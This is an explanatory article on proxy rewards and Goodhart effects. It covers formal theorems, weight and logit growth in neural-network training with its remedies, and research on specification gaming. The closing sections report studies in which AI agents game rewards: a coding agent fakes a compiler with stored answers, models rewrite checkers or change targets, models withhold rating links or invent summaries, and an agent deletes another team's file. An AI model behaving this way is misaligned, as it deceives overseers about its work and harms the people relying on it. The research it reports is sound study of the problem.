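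The rule prevented every fall in the experiments. But it gives up potential gains in true reward, because it is designed for every true reward within the estimated angle, including the most unfavourable one. If the 20-degree ceiling had sloped upwards to the right, towards the true reward's arrow, sliding along it would have raised the true reward by 0.91 per unit, but the rule would still have stopped training there.

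On average, stopping early lost about 10% of the true reward in the random networks, 20% in the trees, 30% in plain grids and 44% in grids with a cliff. About half the runs in the random networks lost almost nothing, while some runs on grids lost everything they could have gained. Even with early stopping, the true reward can fall if the angle between it and the proxy is larger than the designers estimated.

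### Always in the limit, or only sometimes?

Theorem 2 implies that severe harm is certain if optimisation continues for long enough, but in the experiments, a fall of any size occurred in fewer than one case in five. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

One difference is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy gives no weight to something people care about, while most of the proxies in the experiments were blends that contained a share of the true reward, so they usually gave some weight to everything in it. The 19.3% figure therefore partly reflects how many close proxies the researchers chose to include. It doesn't estimate how often a company's reward would go wrong, since companies don't choose rewards by mixing random numbers into the true reward.

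The harm also depends on the shape of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose true value is *x* + *y* and the possible outcomes form a flat-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (8, 8) and (0, 10). True value is highest at (8, 8), where it is 16. A proxy of *x* + *wy* leads to the same corner for any weight *w* between 0.25 and 4, so designers could misjudge the importance of *y* by almost a factor of four without losing any true value. A weight below 0.25 would lead to (10, 0). If the limit is instead the curved budget *x*² + *y*² ≤ 100, any error in the weight reduces true value. A weight of 0.25 leads to about (9.70, 2.43), where true value is 12.13 instead of the maximum of 14.14.

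The settings also differ in how bad outcomes can get. An agent in one of the small worlds can't do worse than the solid's worst corner, whereas Theorem 2 applies when omitted attributes can fall very far. For a real system, it is therefore useful to ask whether the proxy gives any weight to the things people care about, whether raising the proxy uses up something those things depend on, and how far those things can fall.

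Formal work since 2025 has mostly extended the pessimistic side. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how often the proxy contains very large errors, and further optimisation becomes useless in some cases and harmful in others. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks to AI agents. It proves that an optimised agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation leaves out, whichever training method the developers use. This is weaker than Theorem 1, because the agent may still put some effort into those aspects.

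The same paper also argues that the problem gets worse as agents acquire more tools, because the aspects of quality grow with the number of tool combinations, while evaluation grows only in proportion to the number of tools. For example, 10 tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190. If evaluators can run four checks per tool and each check covers one pair, they cover 89% of the pairs with 10 tools but only 42% with 20. The argument is weaker where a single check can cover many combinations, as when a tester examines the finished product and ignores how the agent made it.

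The restaurant agent's objective included everything, but the agent still did harm because the weights were wrong. Cross and colleagues proved that a proxy that includes everything but has the wrong weights leads, at worst, to the worst efficient state. A state is efficient if no attribute can be raised without lowering another. For the website with only revenue and well-being, the worst efficient state has a total of 10, the same as when the objective leaves out well-being.

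Cross and colleagues also looked at proxies that are correct almost everywhere. In their example, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. The agent values three of them exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. An optimiser would therefore choose the collision. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one such error would be enough to cause a collision. Cross and colleagues proved that if outcomes vary continuously, disastrous proxies of this kind exist no matter how small the permitted error is. They say that the proxy in their proof is "not particularly natural", and the proof doesn't show how often training would produce one, which is still an open question.

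In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to measure how much information a safe proxy would need. They considered a very capable agent with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. For example, a coding agent that runs a power grid might be rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could reduce them by loosening the safety thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers can forbid each trick they think of, but there are too many to list.

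Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about people's wishes that a safe proxy must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors, one of which grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to reach, because the proxy then has to identify many safe alternatives in case the first ones prove impossible. In the coding example, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

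The conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the safety threshold is a true value of 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary goal gives about 0.01 (strictly, its average plus half its standard deviation). The first factor is then 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. Even with a billion alternatives, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 0.3 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and argue that the minimum may remain huge because a whole group can be as hard to reach as a single outcome.

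They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designers can supply, there is some proxy that an agent can optimise to a limited degree and do better than an agent with no information. On the website, true value likewise rose from 18 to 19.38 before it fell to 14.14. But the law only guarantees that a good level of optimisation pressure exists, and designers who can't measure true value still have to find it.

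## Do the weights of a neural network run to extreme values?

Training directly changes a network's weights, so Russell's claim seems easy to check there. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has argued that the claim is largely false for deep learning systems. An objective such as predicting the next word doesn't include the size of any weight, yet most weights stay moderate during training, and in very wide networks they barely move. Pope called this example mostly irrelevant. It has little bearing on what a system does in the world, and Pope argued separately that a trained system need not pursue its training objective. But we can follow every step of the arithmetic for weights, and some of them do go to extreme values.

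A toy case illustrates the point about wide networks. Suppose a network's output is the sum of its weights, which all start at zero, and the output should be 2. With two weights, each has to move by 1, but with a million, each has to move by only two millionths. Pope was referring to a theoretical result of this kind. If the starting weights are scaled in a particular way, known as the neural tangent kernel initialisation, the average change in a weight goes to zero as the network gets wider. Real networks have a finite width, so their weights move further.

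### A free direction that stays put

The two-weight network can be trained by gradient descent on the squared error (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)². This error depends only on the sum of the weights, so their difference, *w*₁ − *w*₂, is free. For example, the pairs (1, 1) and (1,000, −998) fit equally well.

The error has the same slope with respect to each weight, so every training step changes both by the same amount. If the weights start at (0, 0), both rise and training ends at (1, 1). If they start at (3, 0), their sum is too large by 1, so both fall by 0.5 and training ends at (2.5, −0.5). The difference between the weights stays the same throughout, so gradient descent could reach (1,000, −998) only if they differed by 1,998 at the start.

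The final size of the weights depends heavily on where they start. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when many settings fit the data equally well under squared error, gradient descent from zero ends at the one with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Engineers start networks with small random weights, so the weights usually stay small in directions the data leaves free, too.

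### A weight that never stops growing

The loss that developers normally use for classifiers and language models is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Unlike squared error, this loss often has no minimum that the weights can reach. For example, if a network has one weight *w* and one training example, and gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), the loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ).

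Any positive *w* makes the right answer the more likely one. Someone who wants only correct answers doesn't care whether *w* is 1 or 1,000, but the loss does depend on it, because a larger *w* means more confidence. The slope of the loss is −1/(1 + eʷ), which gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it. With a step size of 1 and a start at zero, *w* grows like this:

| Training steps | *w* | Probability of the right answer |
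|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 99.9999% |

The weight *w* grows like the logarithm of the number of training steps, so ten times as much training adds only about 2.3 to it. In theory it grows without limit, but reaching 100 would take roughly 10⁴³ steps, which is more than anyone will ever run.

Soudry and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in classifiers with many weights if the data are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary separates all the examples of one class from all those of the other. Adding a small multiple of such a boundary's weights to the current weights raises the score of every example and so lowers its loss. Because this is true whatever the current weights are, the slope of the loss is never zero at finite weights. Gradient descent with small enough steps drives the slope towards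 zero, so the weights must keep growing.

Their main theorem shows that after *t* steps the weights are approximately **ŵ** log *t*, where **ŵ** is a fixed list of numbers. Its direction is that of the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest examples on both sides. Those examples determine the direction because the loss falls off exponentially as an example's score rises. If one example has a score of 10 and another a score of 15, the first pulls on the weights about 150 times as hard.

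The growth isn't harmful in itself here. The loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, but the error in the direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log *t*. A classifier's boundary can therefore keep improving after the classifier gets every training example right and its loss is tiny. Soudry and colleagues suggest this helps explain why further training improves accuracy on new examples.

One contrary example is enough to stop the growth. Suppose the one-weight network is trained on ten identical examples, nine with one label and the tenth with the other. The loss is lowest when the network gives the common label a probability of 90%, which corresponds to a *w* of 2.2. Increasing *w* further adds more loss on the tenth example than it removes on the other nine. Much of language is like this, since several different words could plausibly come next in most sentences.

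Engineers can also stop the growth by adding a penalty on the size of the weight, a simple form of regularisation. If the penalty is (λ/2)*w*², the total slope is zero where λ*w* = 1/(1 + eʷ). With λ at 0.1, *w* stops near 1.63 and the network gives the right answer a probability of 84%. With λ at 0.01, *w* stops near 3.36 and the probability is 97%. Making the penalty ten times weaker only about doubles the final weight, because further growth reduces the loss so little.

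Large models are mostly trained with weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding the penalty. AdamW, a widely used training method, combines decay with steps whose size hardly depends on the slope's steepness. If each step adds at most η to a weight and decay removes ηλ*w*, the two balance when *w* is 1/λ. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, cite this as an approximate upper bound on every weight, so with λ at 0.1, no weight should get much beyond 10.

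Muon, a newer training method, spreads each update more evenly across the directions in a table of weights. According to *AdaMuon* (2025), weights trained with Muon can become too large for bf16, a 16-bit number format, to store precisely. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers is 1/128 between 1 and 2, but grows to 1 between 128 and 256. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) lists weight decay as one of two techniques crucial for using Muon on large models. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) gives a decay coefficient of 0.1 for a Muon set-up that mirrors the training of frontier models.

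Engineers are therefore partly responsible for the moderate weights that Pope pointed to. A network's weights can be moderate because nothing pushes them towards extreme values, or because weight decay counteracts that push.

### Weights whose scale makes no difference

Most large networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. Doubling all the weights that feed into such a layer doubles its input but leaves its output unchanged. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) describes this as decoupling the norm of the weights (their length as a vector) from the objective. The norm is therefore a free variable in Russell's sense. It grows even though the slope of the loss along it is zero, as it was for the difference *w*₁ − *w*₂.

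*AdamP* (2020) explains geometrically why the weights grow. If multiplying the weights **w** by any number *c* leaves the loss unchanged, the derivative of the loss with respect to *c* is zero. That derivative is the dot product of **w** with the gradient, so the gradient is at right angles to **w**. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles to **w** always makes **w** longer.

Suppose the weights are (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the next step is (−0.8, 0.6), which has a length of 1 and is at right angles to the weights. The new weights are (2.2, 4.6), with a length of √26, or about 5.10. If every later step also had a length of 1 and was at right angles to the weights at that point, the length would reach 10 after 75 steps in total, because √(25 + 75) is 10.

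The difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ stayed fixed because its free direction is the same everywhere, so a step at right angles to that direction doesn't change the difference. For a norm, the free direction points outwards from zero and changes as the weights turn. Points of equal norm lie on a circle, and a straight step along a tangent to the circle ends outside it, where the norm is larger. Infinitely small steps would follow the circle, but real training steps are finite. The norm is therefore an exception to the rule that gradient descent does not change a variable when the slope along it is zero.

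This growth slows learning. Turning a long vector through a given angle takes a longer step than turning a short one, and the gradient also gets smaller as the weights get larger. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) showed that the speed of learning depends on the learning rate, which scales the size of every step, divided by the square of the norm. Starting with weights ten times as large therefore has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 100. Slower learning also slows the growth of the norm.

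Weight decay counteracts this growth. If each step in the example had a length of 1 and decay then shrank the weights by 1%, the norm would settle near 7.1. The squared norm would then be about 50, and each step would add 1 to it while decay removed about 1. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) reports that weights reach this sort of balance in practice.

Too much weight decay can also harm training, by making the norm too small. Halving the norm quadruples the effective learning rate, and the steps may become too large. *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) compares gradient steps, which increase the norm, and weight decay, which reduces it, to centrifugal and centripetal forces. In experiments for *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), decay shrank two normalised layers much more than an ordinary layer in the same network.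 The paper identifies this combination of normalisation and weight decay as a cause of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a network's error.

### A constant added to every score

A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. So do logits of 102, 101 and 100, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every result by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The average logit is therefore another free variable.

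In exact arithmetic, gradient descent on the logits would never change that average. The slope for each logit is the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the right answer. If the first of the three words is right, the slopes are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. These add up to zero, so a step raises the right word's logit by the same amount as it lowers the other two combined.

Adam, the method on which AdamW builds, breaks this balance. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of the slope, so each weight moves up or down by the full step size. If the three logits were themselves weights and the step size were 0.1, they would go from 2, 1 and 0 to 2.1, 0.9 and −0.1, and their average would fall from 1 to 0.97. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg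 (2026) trace large logits in language models to a drift of this kind. The model computes each word's logit from a vector of weights called the word's output embedding, and Adam shifts all these vectors in a common direction.

Rounding can also push weights to extreme values. Liu and colleagues trained networks without weight decay until the networks assigned nearly 100% probability to every answer. Once the right answer's logit exceeds the others by about 16, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the slope for the right answer to exactly zero. The tiny slopes for the wrong answers remain, so the slopes no longer sum to zero and the average of the last layer's weights starts to drift. This sets off a feedback loop between those weights and the layer's inputs, and both grow exponentially instead of logarithmically. Eventually an update dozens of times larger than usual returns the network to random guessing.

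Liu and colleagues confirmed this by changing one thing at a time. The spikes disappeared when the researchers computed the loss with 64-bit numbers, and also when they forced the slopes to add up to zero. Without such changes, spikes occurred in all 20 runs with four kinds of image classifier. A fifth kind, ResNet18, had no spikes, apparently because it learned fast enough to leave the unstable region before they could occur.

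In a small GPT-style language model, by contrast, the average logit after 100,000 steps was 183 with the usual precision and 498 with the more precise loss, so rounding had been limiting the logits' growth. Liu and colleagues think the main cause of this growth in language models is the uneven frequency of words, since common words can pull the output embeddings in a shared direction. Removing the average embedding stabilised the logits at either precision.

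Large logits cause errors because computers store large numbers less precisely. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example in which one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The word with the higher logit should have a probability of 14.2%, but this drops to 9.1% if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128. Rounding can therefore make a variable that in theory has no effect on the probabilities change them.

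According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), this instability became known during the training of PaLM, a large Google language model, and its developers proposed a remedy called z-loss. It adds a penalty of 10⁻⁴ × (log *Z*)² to the loss, where *Z* is the sum of the exponentiated logits in the softmax. The penalty is about 0.0006 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and about 1.05 for logits of 102, 101 and 100. The loss now depends on the average logit, so that average is no longer free. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes using the same formula and coefficient.

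Soft-capping and centring are two other remedies. Soft-capping squeezes every logit into a fixed range, usually from −30 to 30. This changes the probabilities, since logits of 102 and 101 both become about 29.93, which almost erases the difference between them. Centring subtracts the average output embedding from every output embedding after each step, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Stollenwerk and colleagues compared these remedies on models with 16 million to 221 million weights, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They measured how much worse the loss was, on average, than at the best learning rate. A low figure means training is stable across a wide range of learning rates.

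| Remedy | 16 million weights | 221 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.306 | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | 0.211 | 0.253 |
| z-loss | 0.054 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 0.032 | 0.073 |
| Centring | 0.028 | 0.061 |

The researchers caution against drawing conclusions from small differences, because whether a run fails is partly chance. But weight decay clearly helped less than the remedies that act directly on the logits, possibly because it shrinks every weight at the same rate, while the problem is in a single shared direction.

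### Attention scores in large models

The attention score is the best-documented example of a quantity that grows to extreme values in recent large models. An attention head controls how much a language model draws on each of the other words when it processes a given word. The head computes a query vector for one word and a key vector for another, and their dot product is the score. A softmax then turns the scores into each word's share of the attention.

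Adding a constant to all the scores still has no effect, but multiplying them by a constant changes how the attention is shared. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the first word 67% of the attention, and multiplying them by ten raises its share to 99.995%. If a head lowers the loss by concentrating on one word, training tends to increase the scale of the scores. *IMU-1* (2026) notes that the sizes of queries and keys can grow without bound, until almost all the attention goes to a single word.

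*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training a model with 53 billion weights using plain Muon. The highest attention scores soon passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to loss spikes and sometimes to complete failure. The company's engineers suspect that Muon's even updates are more likely than Adam's to keep reinforcing directions in which the weights are already large. Attention then compounds the growth, because the score multiplies two sets of weights together.

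For Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, the developers added a method called QK-Clip. After each training step, it checks the highest attention score in every head. If that score is above 100, QK-Clip shrinks the head's query and key weights to bring the score back to 100. For a score of 400, it would halve both the query weights and the key weights of an ordinary head, which divides their product by four.

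The highest scores in Kimi K2 rose quickly to the limit of 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, when they began to fall even though the limit hadn't changed. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once, and none needed it after that. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without a single loss spike.

The run that passed 1,000 was a different and much smaller model, so these figures alone don't prove that clipping caused the difference. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) provides a controlled comparison, using four training runs that collapse without intervention. Clipping the queries and keys prevented collapse in all four, and so did capping the scores at 30 or at 8. Clipping also seems to do little harm. Moonshot AI trained two models with 3 billion weights, one of them with a limit of only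 30, and their losses were almost the same.

Many developers instead normalise the queries and keys, dividing each by its own size before the head multiplies them. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, found that the growth could then move elsewhere. In their models, which predict missing entries in tables, normalisation fixed the size of the queries and keys, but the network then multiplied them by further learned numbers, called gains, which began to grow. The loss stayed almost flat, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed this growth. Pope had mentioned similar weights as an exception, because the gains in some networks' normalisation layers grow into the hundreds.

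Qu and colleagues removed the gains, left each head a single adjustable scale and applied weight decay to it. Training was then stable. But with bf16, the average scale in the first layer of the main network grew to about 30 times its size with another 16-bit format during one stage of training, and predictions got worse.

It is harder to say when an attention score is too large. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) found that runs began to fail when the top score passed about 4,000 with a high learning rate, or about 1,800 with noisy data. In *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), the top score in one head rose from 2 to 209 over 60,000 steps and reached 27,264 by step 86,000, even though a cap limited the growth of the head's weights. Training still became stable, with most of that head's attention on a single word.

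Some attention heads depend on high scores. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a top score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished and widely used model. Scores in 26 to 28 of its heads exceeded 100, the limit Moonshot AI chose for Kimi K2. These heads are attention sinks, which rely on large scores to put most of their attention on a few fixed positions. A limit of 100 would have reduced all of these scores, although they weren't growing and nothing was wrong with the model.

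## What have trained systems exploited when their score left something out?

For decades, researchers have collected cases of trained systems exploiting something their score left out. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average it scored 20% more than human players.

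A simulated robot arm at DeepMind had to stack a red block on a blue one. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. If both blocks are 5 centimetres tall, that face is 5 centimetres above the table whether the red block is stacked correctly or lying upside down on the table. The arm learned to flip the block, which is much easier than stacking it.

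The third case, described in *The Evolved Radio* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002), used a computer search rather than a neural network to find ways to connect transistors. The search kept and varied the circuits whose output came closest to a steady oscillation. Some of the winning circuits produced no oscillation of their own. Like a radio, they picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

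In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied whether stronger agents exploit gaps in their reward more. In one of their four simulated worlds, a network controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. People want short journeys (the true reward), but the network is rewarded for the cars' average speed (the proxy reward). If nine cars travel at 100 km/h while a tenth waits on the slip road, the average is 90 km/h. If the tenth car joins and all ten slow to 80 km/h, the average is only 80. Holding the tenth car back therefore earns more proxy reward, even though that car never completes its journey. Larger networks learned to block the slip road. Across the four worlds, agents with bigger networks, longer training or finer control often got more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly once the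 agent's ability passed a threshold.

All three kinds of coupling (a shared budget, a side effect of the means, and a distorted measurement) appear in these cases:

| Case | Score | Free variable | Coupling | How far it moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | Targets hit | Progress round the course | Shared budget: time spent circling is lost to the race | To the minimum: the boat never finished |
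| Robot arm | Height of the red block's underside | Which way up the block is | Measurement: turning the block raises its underside | 180 degrees, the most possible |
| Evolved circuit | Match to an oscillation | Where the signal comes from | Measurement: a borrowed signal scores as well as a generated one | All the way: the circuit generated nothing itself |
| Traffic network | Average speed | Waiting time on the slip road | Means: holding cars back keeps the motorway fast | To the limit: the waiting cars stopped |

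In each case the free variable went to the edge of what was possible, as Russell's claim predicts. But these cases don't show how often this happens. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known catalogue of them in 2020. People add to catalogues like this when a system does something surprising, not when nothing goes wrong, so sixty entries could come from a hundred training runs or a hundred thousand. People are also less likely to report a variable that moved only slightly.

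### Coding agents and the tests they cannot see

To get a rate, researchers need to compare the score in every run with a second measure that is closer to true value and that the system can't optimise. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs on their own. Its 30 tasks range from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which checks each feature separately. The hidden second set checks the same features in combination and requires nothing beyond the specification. The gap between the two pass rates shows how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

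Almost all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In one database task, the visible tests covered joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups, each in its own query. One agent wrote separate code for each operation and passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had brought in.

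In the most extreme case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced a "compiler" that only looked up stored answers. A real compiler translates other programs into instructions for a machine. Codex used an existing one to work out the correct output for each visible test, then stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The score was the number of visible tests passed, and the free variable was whether the compiler worked on any other program. The two were coupled through measurement, because a stored answer scored the same as a translated one.

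An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests, so more optimisation pressure reduced the hidden score from 43% to zero. This case was extreme, but longer searches didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores for other agents either, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew.

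Gaps were also larger on bigger tasks. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 on tasks of over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, but the trend fits the argument in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that the number of combinations grows faster than the number of checks.

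A gap may appear because the agent can't do better, rather than because the score pushed it away from good work. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could handle combinations but had had little reason to before. In the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and in several others it hardly changed, probably because the work was too difficult. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many more cases like the database. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives another reason not to count every gap as a hack. In its coding tests, a language model judge was very good at recognising clear cases of hacking, and hidden tests added little to its verdicts.

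### A score that training made worse to follow

SpecBench measures finished models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) examines the effects of training itself, using a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds. The language model receives a grid of characters and a list of moves. It earns an observed reward, while a hidden reward records how well it does what the designers intended.

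One of these worlds, Boat Race, is a small version of CoastRunners. The model earns observed reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress round the track. Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping onto an arrow, off it and back on again. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before each move, completed laps instead.

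Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the observed reward. All four did badly on both rewards before training. Training produced a gap between the two rewards in the two largest models, which afterwards had an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race but a hidden reward close to zero. A model that completes laps can get a hidden reward of about 50.

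Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of about 24 for its laps, almost the same as the trained models earned by going back and forth. The score therefore gives a model little incentive to make progress round the track, which is the free variable here. The behaviour a model learns depends largely on which one it tries first, and stepping back onto the nearest arrow is easier to find than a whole lap. Once the model has found that move, training reinforces it and the model stops trying others.

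In another world, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a penalised square. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it. After training, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. This free variable moved in the wrong direction but not to its limit.

Several standard remedies failed. Çağatan and Zhao gave credit for individual steps instead of whole games, told the models to explore, and let them see ten past moves instead of two. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the gaming, and one ten times larger made the models incoherent. But reinforcement learning did work in a world where the observed and hidden rewards were the same and the layout changed between training and testing. The models there went from strongly negative rewards to good ones.

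The prompts never stated the goal, so some of the failures before training may have been wrong guesses about it. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which had not been trained on the game, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. That was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also got a high hidden reward by accident in a world that tests whether a model avoids being switched off. It mistook the off-switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

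### How a few bad examples start the process

If training reinforces whatever a model tries, then whether it hacks should depend on its habits before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The model can edit both the file that holds the numbers and target and the program that checks the answer. It can earn the reward without solving the problem by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the checker to accept any answer.

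The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though they had the same loophole.

Next, before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) to imitate worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. Following the usual practice, they started with about 16,000 answers and kept only the 15,599 that passed the checker. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed because o4-mini had tampered with the files. The filter couldn't remove them because it relied on the same checker that the tampering had fooled.

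That was enough to change the outcome for several models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hadn't learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning it still almost never hacked, but it began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and in the final evaluation it hacked 96.3% of the problems. Correct answers became rarer as hacking spread. The free variable was the correctness of the arithmetic, and the coupling was again through measurement, because the model could edit the test.

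A few examples can matter because training can only reward a hack that the model tries. Suppose a training run draws 100,000 answers. If the model tries the hack once in a million answers, there is only about a one in ten chance that the hack will appear even once, so training usually has no hack to reward. If the model tries it once in a hundred answers, the hack will appear about 1,000 times even before training makes it more common.

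The examples also influenced how the models hacked. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the checker. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that had discovered hacking without examples, hacked about 60% of the problems, always by changing the target. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 good examples with hacks. Hacking began later with 5% than with the larger shares, which suggests that the proportion of bad examples matters as well as their presence.

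But Llama3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, even though it was given the same examples and trained on the same reward. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that a difference in its earlier training explains this. They also found that models that had learned to hack in the game did so on ordinary coding problems.

### Does training to reason increase gaming?

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for the same effect in models that developers had already released. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and developers usually train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

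The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, a model handles customer complaints and has to send each customer a link for rating its service. It can raise its average rating by leaving out the link when the customer is angry, so the free variable is which customers are asked for a rating. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. An automatic check covers only the format, so an invented summary passes. A third gives the model a sales quota that it can reach only by recording invalid sales.

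All the leading models gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often. To isolate the effect of training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four gamed more often after the training, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with developers having used many coding problems in training.

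Part of the increase may reflect the later models' greater ability, since the earlier model in a pair sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to be able to game it. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate the answers of reasoning models, so that comparison probably understates the effect.

Letting a finished model reason for longer had a weaker effect. Every model gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of the six the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

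### How often current models do it

Several organisations now measure gaming in the newest models. One is the security company Gray Swan (2026), which published its results on 1 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the company ran each model five times through each of 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. It counted three kinds of hack: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

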